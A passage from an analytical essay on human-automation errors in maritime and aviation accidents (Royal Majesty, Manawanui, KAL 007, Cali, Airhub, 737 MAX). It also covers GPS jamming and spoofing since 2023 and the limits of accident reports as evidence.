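The *Royal Majesty* is an awkward example of delayed human error, because the voyage's original fault was a broken connection. Lützhöft and Dekker acknowledge that the change of mode required no initial input from the crew. The depth alarm fits their claim better, because its setting suited the harbour, nobody changed it, and it did no harm until the ship reached the shoals the following night.

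It is also unclear how much the autopilot's autonomy mattered. If a helmsman had steered 336° by hand for the whole voyage while the officers plotted positions from the same receiver, the wind would have pushed the ship about as far off course, and the plots would have looked just as good. The harmful automation was the system that fixed the ship's position and displayed it on a convincing map. A navigator who knew they were using dead reckoning would have allowed for the wind and treated the position as uncertain by the second evening.

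The accident therefore supports the conclusion that automation can delay the discovery of an error when it presents an estimate as a measurement and uses that estimate in its own checks. This is narrower than the rule that more autonomy reduces the chance to recover. Someone who deliberately interfered with satellite signals could exploit the same weakness even if the cable were intact.

### Not knowing what is steering the ship

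HMNZS *Manawanui*, a Royal New Zealand Navy ship with 75 people aboard, was surveying a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 when it went aground within minutes of the first sign of trouble. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, according to the shipping news report *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (DCN, 2025). The crew tried to turn to starboard, but the ship did not respond.

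The crew of HMNZS Manawanui did not realise that the autopilot was still on. According to the timeline in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), they concluded that the controls for the thrusters, which drive and steer the ship, had failed. They took further actions that should have stopped the ship, but it sped up instead. At about 18:17 it hit the reef at more than 10 knots, and it travelled another 635 metres before coming to rest. The crew did not disengage the autopilot until 18:27. They abandoned the ship that evening, and it sank the next morning.

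The crew of the New Zealand Navy ship made an ordinary mode error. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* reported that the thruster controls had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. Unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, the crew noticed at once that something was wrong, but they misdiagnosed it as a thruster failure. The standard procedure for such a failure should have prompted them to check that the ship was under manual control, but they did not.

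Nobody on the *Royal Majesty* detected the fault in the 33 hours before the surprise, so the long delay did not help the crew recover. On the *Manawanui*, the surprise came as soon as the crew tried to turn. Both crews then had only about two to five minutes to work out what was happening. The *Manawanui* case shows that an automation surprise can be just as hard to recover from without a long delay, if the ship is close to danger and the crew's first explanation is wrong.

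Their explanation was natural, since thruster controls seem broken when a ship doesn't respond to them. The court of inquiry nevertheless described the direct cause as a series of human errors. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve further factors, including training, supervision, haste and distraction, but not the design of the controls. The navy's chief, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, did mention a related problem, saying that the navy's ships had so little in common that sailors had to adapt to new procedures whenever they changed ships.

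The Norwegian ferry *Godfjord* ran aground in 2015 because of the opposite mistake. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident* (2017) found that the captain believed he had switched on the autopilot and set a course. He turned to unfinished work orders on the chart table, and the lookout had not come up to the bridge. For several minutes the ferry turned steadily to port with nobody steering or navigating, until it hit the shore.

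The autopilot on the *Godfjord* was off, so it was not hiding an error, but the captain believed it was steering and turned his attention from the ship to paperwork. A captain who expected to steer by hand would be very unlikely to do that, so the availability of automation changed the kind of error he could make. But the delay was only a few minutes, and a clear indication that the autopilot was off might have ended it.

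### Sleep is a different problem

A grounding can also involve an autopilot without an automation surprise. On 30 June 2014, about 15 minutes after leaving the quay, the skipper of the Norwegian workboat *Nora Victoria* set the autopilot for a beacon on the northern tip of Finnøy island. AIBN's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) found that he then fell asleep and the boat ran aground on that tip. It later sank because it was pulled free with punctured hulls and open internal doors.

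The autopilot took the boat where the skipper had pointed it, and he had not misunderstood it. The autopilot's autonomy still contributed, because a boat that holds its own course can travel a long way with nobody awake. Steering by hand also gives a tired person something to do, although car drivers still fall asleep at the wheel.

In a better-known case, the container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore near Trondheim at about 16 knots on 22 May 2025 and stopped seven metres from a cabin. Schuler (2025) reported in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch. CBS News (2025) quoted a Norwegian news agency as saying that he had not changed course as he should have when entering the Trondheim fjord.

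The ship had a watch alarm, which is meant to detect when an officer has stopped responding. Inspectors confirmed that it had been off before the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). Had it been on, it might have woken the officer or brought someone else to the bridge. In this respect the ship was using too little automation, and the missing part was a simple monitor with no control over the steering.

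These facts come from the police, inspectors and news reports. In mid-2026, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's list of published reports did not include an investigation of the *NCL Salten*. The known facts point to sleep and a disabled alarm rather than automation surprise. Automation could still have made sleep more likely by leaving the officer with little to do, but so could night work, long hours or poor rest. Distinguishing between these causes would require his work and sleep records.

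### Counting the part automation played

Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch* describes a book chapter that treats the *NCL Salten* and several other well-known accidents as human-factors problems with common traits, such as heavy mental workload and information spread over many screens. In the chapter's most specific example, an alarm on one ship sounded every five minutes, and the first officer had to leave his lookout position and walk to the back of the bridge to silence it. Over time he stopped investigating what the alarms meant.

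This is good evidence that officers can learn to ignore badly designed alarms. We can learn little from it about how many groundings automation causes, because the chapter's cases are prominent accidents with differing causes. The *NCL Salten* fits the group poorly in one respect, because its watch alarm was off.

The NTSB report quotes a 1995 paper by Rothblum and colleagues on a study of 100 marine casualties. Inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of them, and poor human-factors design of equipment partly caused a third. These figures support the NTSB's concern about training and design, but they cover all kinds of marine casualties and equipment, so they don't show how often automation contributes to groundings.

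The most frequent equipment problem in that study was the misuse or non-use of radar. Failing to use an aid is a different mistake from trusting one too much. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made both mistakes, relying on the map display while the second radar, which could have shown them Nantucket, was switched off.

To test the claim about automation, a count of groundings would need to record what the automation was doing in each case, what the crew believed it was doing, and when the two began to differ. If coders recorded only whether an autopilot was on, they would group the *Nora Victoria*, whose skipper was asleep, with the *Manawanui*, whose crew did not know what was steering. They would also leave out the *Godfjord*, whose captain wrongly thought the autopilot was on.

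## Accident reports in the air: errors that surfaced after hours, minutes and seconds

Airliners record flight data continuously, so investigators can usually time an error more precisely in an air accident than in a ship grounding. The errors and faults in the following cases lasted from about four minutes to more than five hours.

### Korean Air 007: five hours on one heading

Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747, took off from Anchorage for Seoul at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983. Its route passed over a radio beacon at Bethel, in western Alaska, and then followed a chain of waypoints around the Soviet coast. The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2011) explains that the aircraft would be mostly out of range of ground beacons after Bethel. There, the crew needed the inertial navigation system (INS) to guide the autopilot.

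The autopilot had a heading mode, which held the compass heading the pilot selected, and an INS mode, which followed the programmed route. The crew used heading mode to turn towards Bethel. Three minutes after take-off, the aircraft settled on a heading of about 245°. It kept that heading for nearly five and a half hours, until a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

In 1993, after obtaining the flight recorders, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, found no fault in the equipment. It concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or selected INS mode too late, and had failed to notice that the INS was not steering. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, INS mode took over only within 7.5 miles of the programmed route. Until the aircraft came within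 that distance, the autopilot kept flying the old heading. The aircraft passed about 12 nautical miles north of Bethel, so by then selecting INS mode would have had no effect.

The crew of Korean Air Lines 007 had a working INS that could have shown them how far they were from their route, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s displays all relied on a false position. But the crew had little reason to check. Code7700's *Case Study Korean Air Lines 007* describes how they kept reporting that they were on track from one waypoint to the next while flying roughly parallel to the route. An INS can register a waypoint as passed when the aircraft draws level with it, even some way to one side, so the waypoints may have appeared to go by normally. The 747's mode display also did not show heading mode, which the displays on most later aircraft do.

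At 18:05 the crew talked by radio with another Korean Air flight that they believed was nearby, and the two crews found that they had different winds. This was a clue to the navigation error, but neither crew suspected one, and the attack came about 20 minutes later.

This is the aviation case that best fits Lützhöft and Dekker's rule. The crew had hours to correct the error with a single turn, but they never discovered it. However, heading mode is less autonomous than INS mode, since it needs a pilot for every turn. The danger came from the crew's belief that the more capable mode was steering, much as the captain of the *Godfjord* believed that his autopilot was on. ICAO also reviewed similar navigation errors and found that crews quite often forgot to return to INS mode after using heading mode, for instance to avoid bad weather. Other crews had survived this mistake, and it was fatal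 here partly because of what lay to the right of the route.

### Cali: a wrong beacon and four minutes

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. It had left nearly two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, says the controller offered the crew a straight-in approach to the other end of the runway. They accepted after a four-second discussion. They then had to find the new chart, reprogram the flight computer and descend faster, within a few minutes and in a mountain valley.

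Two entries in the flight computer misled the crew. The captain had already set it to fly direct to Cali, which removed every waypoint in between from the display. One of these was Tulua, the beacon where the new approach began. The crew passed Tulua without realising it and then spent much of their remaining time looking for it. Boeing had developed software that kept such waypoints on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

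The other entry was for Rozo, a beacon close to the runway that the approach chart identified by the letter R. Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, had the same letter and radio frequency. The computer's database could not store two beacons under one identifier, so the supplier gave R to Romeo, which served the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. When one of the pilots entered R, the computer listed twelve beacons in order of distance, and Rozo was not among them. The pilot chose the first, Romeo, 132 miles to the east-northeast, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while still descending.

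In later simulator tests, the map showed a dashed line pointing east-northeast before the pilot confirmed the entry. The airline required pilots to verify such a change and get the other pilot's agreement, but these pilots did not do so.

The turn began at about 21:37, and within two minutes the crew knew something was wrong. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were, and the captain soon admitted that he didn't know. They still had 2 minutes and 39 seconds before the recording ended. Climbing would have been safe wherever they were, but they kept descending while the captain tried to find Tulua on the computer. They then turned right to get back in line with the runway, but a mountain was in the way.

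The controller had no radar, but he noticed something odd, as someone outside the *Royal Majesty* had. The captain's requests made little sense to him, and he told investigators that he would have said so if the pilots had spoken Spanish.

The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15, 13 seconds before the end of the recording. The pilots applied full power within two seconds and raised the nose, but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had extended to descend faster. An initial study found that if the pilots had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft would have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and might well have cleared the ridge. At least eight types of jet retracted their speedbrakes automatically at full power, but the 757 did not, and the lack of this small piece of automation may have contributed to the deaths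 of 159 people. However, Boeing's engineers warned that adding it could make the 757's nose pitch unexpectedly.

Aeronautica Civil concluded that the crew's actions caused the accident. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* reproduces the official contributing factors, which include the way the computer dropped waypoints and used different names for beacons. The investigators also found many parallels with a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain while trying to find their position on the computer. American Airlines had used that accident to train more than 95% of its pilots, probably including these two, but the training did not help them recognise that they were in the same situation.

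### Airhub: a wrong number that every check confirmed

An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so pilots have to set it to the current local pressure, adjusted to sea level. Near the ground, the altimeter reads about 28 feet too high for every hectopascal (hPa) that this setting is too high.

On 23 May 2022 an Airbus A320 operated by Airhub Airlines was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle airport in heavy rain, with 178 people aboard. Engineers were working on the instrument landing system (ILS), the radio beams that usually guide aircraft down to that runway. The crew therefore used an approach in which satellites provided the horizontal position and the altimeter provided the height. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the French investigators' report, found that at 11:32:24 a controller gave the crew a pressure of 1011 hPa instead of 1001. The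 aircraft was then too low for the whole approach by about

10 hPa × 28 feet per hPa = 280 feet.

The automation accurately followed a path that was in the wrong place. The captain recalled that the co-pilot compared their altitude with their distance from the runway at every nautical mile, and each time the aircraft seemed to be on the slope. These checks could not reveal the error because they used the same altimeter setting as the guidance. This matches the theoretical case where the controller and the checks share a false source.

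The crew did have independent evidence. The main displays were showing readings from a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. The airport's recorded weather information had also given 1001, and both pilots had written that figure down before the descent. The captain explained that he tended to trust a controller's figure because it was more recent. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU operated by Airhub Airlines* (2024) notes that neither the airline nor the manufacturer required crews to check the setting against another source.

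Three minutes after giving Airhub the wrong pressure, the controller gave the same figure to an easyJet crew. The crew read back the correct figure, 1001, but the controller did not notice the difference.

A ground proximity alarm sounded in the control tower at 11:41:32, when the aircraft was 239 feet above the ground. The tower controller took nine seconds to call the crew, who said they did not hear him. By then the crew thought they had reached the minimum height for continuing without seeing the runway. The crew could not see it, partly because controllers had forgotten to switch on the approach lights, so they broke off the landing. At 11:41:50 the aircraft was 6 feet above the ground and 0.9 nautical miles from the runway.

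The crew made a routine decision to climb, still unaware of the error, and flew a second approach with the same wrong setting. The tower alarm sounded again, but this time they came out of the cloud more than 600 feet up, saw the runway and corrected their path by eye. The captain did not learn that anything unusual had happened until the chief pilot telephoned two days later. The onboard terrain warning never sounded. BEA's *Final report, A320 (9H-EMU), vicinity Paris CDG France, 23 May 2022* (2024) attributes this to an outdated version of the warning system, which no rule had required the airline to upgrade.

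The same wrong setting would not have lowered the aircraft on an ILS approach, because the radio beam doesn't depend on the altimeter. French incident reports from 2020 to 2022 fit this. ILS approaches accounted for 58% of reports of wrong altimeter settings, and satellite approaches for 13%. But in eight reports a wrong setting coincided with a ground proximity alarm in the tower, and six of those involved satellite approaches, while only one involved an ILS approach. Eight cases are few, and the reports did not distinguish satellite approaches that rely on the altimeter from those that do not. They still suggest that the harm from the same error can depend on where the guidance gets its data. BEA's *Final report summary* (2024) warned that safety on approach would decline substantially as Europe replaced many ILS approaches with ones that rely on the altimeter, unless airlines and airports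 adopted a satellite method that works without it.

The autopilot's autonomy is not to blame, though. In 1995 a Learjet crew on a medical flight to Masset, Canada, set their altimeter too high on a much simpler approach, guided only by a radio beacon. The plane was about 950 feet too low and hit the water, killing all five people aboard.

### The 737 MAX: a system with too much authority

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling in manual flight with the flaps up and a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When this angle appeared too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the first accident, notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

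Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with a left sensor whose reading was off by 21°. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The crew then saw messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They knew immediately that something was wrong, but they did not know about MCAS, because neither the aircraft's flight manual nor their training mentioned it.

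About two minutes later the flaps reached the fully up position and MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up with the switches on their controls, but MCAS repeatedly pushed it down again. They had started the checklist for mismatched airspeed readings. The checklist that applied was for a runaway stabiliser, which is when the horizontal surface on the tail moves when it shouldn't. It would have led them to the switches that cut off the electric motor moving that surface. The aircraft hit the sea about nine minutes after MCAS first activated, killing all 189 people aboard.

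Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. They stopped MCAS with the cut-out switches and continued to Jakarta with the control column still shaking. The fault was therefore survivable, at least for that crew. But they did not report the shaking or their use of the switches. That information would have helped engineers find the cause. Without it, the next crew had to discover the problem again in the air.

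On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) found that an angle-of-attack sensor began giving wrong readings shortly after take-off. The final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to the faulty readings.

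The NTSB replied that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reported that the American investigators also thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Their version of the probable cause included both MCAS and the crew's inadequate use of trim and engine power.

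The two MAX accidents support the claim that automation is dangerous when it has a lot of authority and does not show the crew what it is doing. Many alarms went off in the cockpit, but none identified MCAS. The accidents don't support the claim about long delays, because MCAS acted for seconds at a time and affected the aircraft immediately. Boeing later reduced the system's authority and gave it a second source of data, which is consistent with the first claim. Boeing said that MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, only once in response to a false reading, and never so strongly that pilots could not override it with the control column.

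### Comparing the delays

| Flight | Error or fault | What the automation did with it | What could have revealed it | When the crew noticed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 007 | Autopilot left in heading mode, or switched to INS mode too late | Held one heading for nearly 5½ hours | Distance from route on the INS; different winds reported by another crew | Never, as far as the recordings show | None |
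| American 965, Cali | R entered for Rozo, which selected Romeo | Turned the aircraft towards mountains | Line on the map display; the other pilot's check | Confused within 2 minutes; knew of the terrain only from the alarm | 2 min 39 s from the first confusion; 13 s from the alarm |
| Airhub, Paris | Altimeter set 10 hPa too high | Followed a path 280 feet too low | Pilots' own notes; radio altimeter | Not during the flight | None for the crew; 18 s from the tower alarm to the lowest point |
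| Lion Air 610 | Sensor reading 21° wrong | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | A comparison of the two sensors; a full report from the previous crew | At lift-off, but did not identify the cause | About 11 min from lift-off; 9 min from the first MCAS action |
| Ethiopian 302 | Sensor failed shortly after take-off | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | A comparison of the two sensors | Shortly after take-off, from the stall warning | Less than 6 min |

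The length of the delay is a poor guide to how hard recovery was. The wrong setting on the Airhub flight had been in place for 9 minutes and 26 seconds when the aircraft reached its lowest point, about as long as the Lion Air crew had after MCAS first acted. The Airhub crew could have corrected the setting in seconds by turning a knob, but did not know it was wrong. The Lion Air crew knew from the start that something was wrong but could not work out what.

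In the condition for recovery (D + C ≤ L), detection time (D) was decisive for Korean Air and Airhub, and correction time (C) for the MAX. Both mattered at Cali, because the crew noticed fairly quickly that they were confused, but not that they were in danger. An earlier first warning alone would have helped the Korean Air and Airhub crews much more than the MAX crews, who already had too many warnings.

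### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Accident reports from sea and air are best at establishing how an accident happened and the order of events. At Cali, investigators recovered the planned route from a memory chip in the wreckage and reproduced the turn towards Romeo in a simulator. On the *Royal Majesty*, a printed course log showed when the satellite signal disappeared. With such evidence, one accident is enough to prove that a failure can happen in a particular way.

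The records have gaps, often at the point where a person gave the machine an instruction. The Cali aircraft did not record the pilots' entries in the flight computer, so nobody knows which pilot selected Romeo. ICAO could not tell whether the Korean Air crew had forgotten to select INS mode or had selected it too late. The Airhub cockpit voice recording did not survive, so the account of what happened in the cockpit depends on the pilots' memories of a flight that had seemed normal to them.

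Knowing the precise sequence of events also does not settle what caused an accident. The Ethiopian and American investigators had the same flight data but disagreed about how much the crew contributed. Naming a cause is partly a judgement about what people could reasonably have done differently. Even the starting point of the delay is a choice. For Lion Air, it could be when MCAS first pushed the nose down, nine minutes before the crash, or when the faulty sensor was installed in Bali the day before. Someone who started from the installation could present the accident as a long delay, although the crew who died had only minutes to respond.

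Hindsight makes these judgements harder. The flight computer had often confused the pilots of flight 965 before, and they had usually resolved the confusion by continuing to use it, but a reader who knows that the flight hit a mountain will see each odd remark in the cockpit as a warning. The Airhub captain regarded his flight as uneventful. If the cloud had been a few hundred feet higher, he would probably have seen the runway, adjusted his path and landed, and his error would have seemed trivial or gone unnoticed.

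The other main difficulty is selection bias, because investigators write full reports about errors that did serious harm or nearly did, and people catch most errors before that point. Accident reports will therefore contain many late discoveries even if late discovery is rare. The easyJet crew who received the same wrong pressure would not normally appear in an accident report, and we know about them only because BEA was investigating the Airhub flight.

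Accident reports alone can give a misleading picture of how automation affects safety. Suppose pilots of older aircraft make 5,000 wrong entries a year and fail to correct 1% of them in time to prevent an accident, while pilots of highly automated aircraft make 1,000 and fail to correct 2%. If both groups fly the same amount, the older aircraft have 50 accidents and the automated ones have 20. Someone who read only the 20 reports would find an error discovered too late in every one and might conclude that automation had made flying more dangerous. Errors are harder to recover from in the automated aircraft, but those aircraft are still safer overall. Distinguishing the two effects requires accident rates and a count of the errors that ended harmlessly.

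BEA, the French safety authority, tried to make such a count for wrong altimeter settings, but the data were incomplete. It found 146 reports from 2020 to 2022, while a search of the European database found only 32 from France for 2011 to 2021. Only one French airline, Air France, systematically searched its flight data for the error, so the number of reports partly depends on which airlines look for it. BEA also could not calculate an error rate for each type of approach, because no organisation records how often aircraft fly each type. The French reports suggest that late discovery is common and usually harmless. In 44% of them, nobody found the error until the aircraft was below the minimum height or on the ground.

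Accident reports also cannot show what would have happened with less automation. At Cali, a pilot tuning an old-fashioned radio to the frequency that Rozo and Romeo shared would probably have picked up Rozo, which was much closer. But he would also have had to navigate through the valley at night without a moving map, and airliners were flying into mountains long before they had flight computers. Removing the automation would have removed one error but made others possible, and investigators cannot tell from the wreckage how often those would have happened.

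## False satellite positions on ships and aircraft since 2023

Since 2023, military transmitters near war zones have sent false satellite positions to thousands of aircraft and ships. Most crews finished their journeys safely, so this evidence includes many harmless outcomes that accident reports leave out. It also allows a comparison between a failure that equipment can report and one that it often can't.

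Ships and airliners find their position using signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. Crews commonly call all such systems GPS, after the American one. The signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver loses the satellites and can report that it has no position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position, altitude or time. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver only lost its signal, but it kept sending estimated positions, which made the failure about as hard to notice as spoofing.

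OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) is the fullest account of what spoofing does to aircraft. OPSGROUP is an association of people who work in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others took part in the workgroup. According to the report, a spoofer can first jam the real signals and then broadcast slightly louder false ones, so the signal strength looks normal to the receiver. Receivers have a built-in test that recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. The test can expose one faulty satellite, but it uses the same signals as the position it checks, so if every signal is false, all the calculations agree and the test misses the error.

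The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) that the effects of jamming are typically immediate and noticeable, while spoofing may be harder to detect and therefore poses more risk. EASA also warns that crews have no cockpit alert to distinguish the two, and that their side effects overlap.

### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

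Newer flight management systems use whichever position source reports the highest accuracy. A spoofed satellite receiver can report high accuracy, so the system may select it, and the aircraft may then drift or turn off its route. The false position can also prevent the system from using the ground radio beacons that should expose the error. The computer looks up each beacon's location in a database, and if it wrongly calculates that the aircraft is over Beirut, it rejects the beacons that are actually nearby as too distant.

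A standalone inertial system is immune to spoofing in flight, although a crew can give it a false starting position on the ground. Since about 2010, many aircraft have had hybrid systems, which use GPS to correct the gradual drift of the inertial position. Hybrid systems are more accurate in normal use but can accept false GPS data. They also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect.

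GPS also sets the aircraft's clock. If the clock is wrong, the aircraft can lose its text-message link with controllers, because computers on the ground may reject messages with timestamps that are too old or in the future.

The most serious effect is on the terrain warning. The basic version keeps working because it measures height above the ground by radio. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the terrain ahead, and relies on GPS for altitude. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) tells pilots to stop the flight management system from using GPS, but warns that this does not protect the terrain warning, although many pilots thought it did.

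### Effects that appear after the aircraft has left

False terrain warnings are the best-documented delayed effect. OPSGROUP explains that the corrupted altitude causes false alerts later in the flight, and that the enhanced system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS returns. EASA also lists false "PULL UP" commands during cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led crews to climb steeply without telling controllers. A crew may therefore hear the alarm hours after flying through the interference, on approach to an airport where nobody is transmitting false signals.

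These alarms are loud, so the crew can notice the fault by then, but they may struggle to decide whether to believe the warning. According to OPSGROUP, pilots had learned to be suspicious of terrain warnings and were responding later, and it feared that they would ignore genuine ones. Spoofing can therefore slow a crew's response to a real mountain on a later flight, when their GPS is working.

OPSGROUP also describes how a receiver could seem to recover and then fail again. Each satellite broadcasts its own orbit, with an expiry time. Suppose a spoofer gives the receiver false orbits for satellites below the horizon, with an expiry time some hours ahead. When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver picks up the real satellites overhead and its position looks normal. An hour or more later, those satellites set and others rise. The receiver combines the newly risen satellites' real signals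 with the false orbits in its memory, which have not yet expired, and the position gradually gets worse.

OPSGROUP calls this scenario plausible and offers one flight as possible evidence. On 1 August 2024, United flight 83 from Delhi to Newark encountered spoofing early in the flight, and its recorded track was jagged for the rest of the journey, whereas an inertial system drifting without GPS would have produced a smooth error. The flight is good evidence that the effects of spoofing can last for many hours, but weaker evidence for a hidden fault, because the track never seemed to recover. However, EASA lists misleading positions that appear after an aircraft has left the affected area, for example during approach.

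### Who noticed, and how crews recovered

Air traffic controllers provide the best evidence that crews sometimes notice spoofing late. They regularly saw aircraft leaving Larnaca, Beirut and Tel Aviv on the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted areas, and told OPSGROUP that the crews were often unaware until a controller alerted them. A controller's radar provides a check that doesn't depend on the aircraft's GPS, and the Korean Air 007 crew had no such check for most of their flight.

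Much spoofing is easy to notice, though. The position may jump to a distant airport, the date may change, or the display may show zero speed over the ground. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft, so the false positions were probably not designed to convince airline pilots. Crews would find it harder to notice if a spoofer moved the position gradually away from the true one.

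Crews that noticed the false position could navigate by radio beacons or an unaffected inertial position, land using the instrument landing system, or ask a controller for headings. OPSGROUP's guidance also recommends comparing the aircraft's clock with a wristwatch, an easy independent check because spoofers often send the wrong time. In the first wave, over northern Iraq in September 2023, some crews could no longer navigate without help from controllers, according to OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024).

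One control centre's records suggest that most crews could manage alone. From January to July 2024, the centre logged 2,021 reports of interference and classified 595 of them as spoofing. Controllers had to direct about 19% of the aircraft (382) by radar. The centre also recorded 36 terrain warnings and 8 unauthorised climbs that it blamed on spoofing.

OPSGROUP counted 41,000 flights worldwide that encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. According to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*, the US Federal Aviation Administration put the number of spoofing reports at about 900 a day in June 2025. These figures don't establish a decline, because the first came from aircraft tracking data and the second from reports. In July 2026, EASA wrote that interference was still growing in intensity and sophistication, but did not consider it an unsafe condition that required mandatory action.

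These figures don't measure how much later crews notice spoofing than jamming, because the control centre did not divide the 382 aircraft between the two and its summary gives no detection times. Spoofed flights also cluster near wars, where many crews have been warned, and jamming often comes first and alerts them. Both would make spoofing seem easier to detect than it would be on an ordinary route. Missing reports would have the same effect, because crews that never notice a false position don't report it.

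Airlines could use their own flight data to measure the time between the GPS position first diverging from the purely inertial one and the crew first responding. They could also compare aircraft that have hybrid inertial systems with aircraft that have self-contained ones, to test whether an independent source of position leads to earlier detection.

### A crew that knew its GPS had failed

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) covers the crash of an air ambulance, a Beech King Air, in New Mexico on 14 May 2026. All four people aboard died. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the jamming had been announced in advance.

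*GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives the timeline. The aircraft took off at 23:52. Just after midnight, a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet too high, and they replied that they were descending and had lost GPS. The controller gave them a heading and arranged for the military to stop jamming. At 00:08 they reported seeing Ruidoso, their destination, and received clearance for a visual approach, which made them responsible for avoiding terrain on a moonless night. Air traffic control then told the military it could resume jamming. At 00:15 the aircraft hit a ridge.

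The crew had about a quarter of an hour after reporting the failure, much longer than the crews at Cali or on the *Manawanui* had after their first sign of trouble. But they could not locate the ridge just by knowing that GPS had failed. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* notes that the preliminary report names no probable cause, and that the crew had received notices about the jamming. The airport's weather station was also out of service, so the crew could not use either of the airport's instrument approaches.

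The jamming may have been a safety measure. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby missile range, said that some involve spoofing. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*, he explained that the Army surrounds these tests with jammers so that the false signals do not mislead civil aircraft. He thought the King Air had probably encountered this "cover jamming". If so, the Army had replaced false positions, which pilots might not notice, with a loss of GPS, which they would. That is a reasonable choice if pilots have another way to navigate, but every crew in range loses GPS.

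### Groundings and collisions at sea

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 while crossing the Red Sea from Sudan. gCaptain reported that the British naval reporting centre UKMTO had said the day before that GPS interference lasting hours was affecting several ships' navigation systems. Three days after the grounding, The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea Is a Possible Victim* (2025) described the link between interference and the grounding as speculation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* made a stronger case, using tracking data that showed abnormal positions before the ship grounded.

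The data come from AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their GPS positions to each other. They are good evidence that the *Antonia* was receiving false positions, but they don't show whether its officers steered by them. The *Royal Majesty*'s false position stayed steadily on the planned track, but the *Antonia*'s broadcast track was erratic, so its officers may well have noticed the fault and had no good substitute for GPS. Finding out whether they noticed would require the bridge recordings or the officers' testimony.

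In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) attribute the grounding to spoofing, citing earlier reports. Their own finding is that ships at the same location were already broadcasting the same pattern of false positions in January 2025. The hazard had therefore existed for months, and a survey like theirs could have identified it in time to warn the crew.

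The link to interference is weaker for the tanker *Front Eagle*, which collided with another tanker, the *Adalynn*, off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025. The ship-tracking firm Windward found that the *Front Eagle* had suffered severe jamming hours earlier. Its owner blamed an unspecified navigational error. Both ships were in an area of intense interference, according to gCaptain, but so were many others that did not collide.

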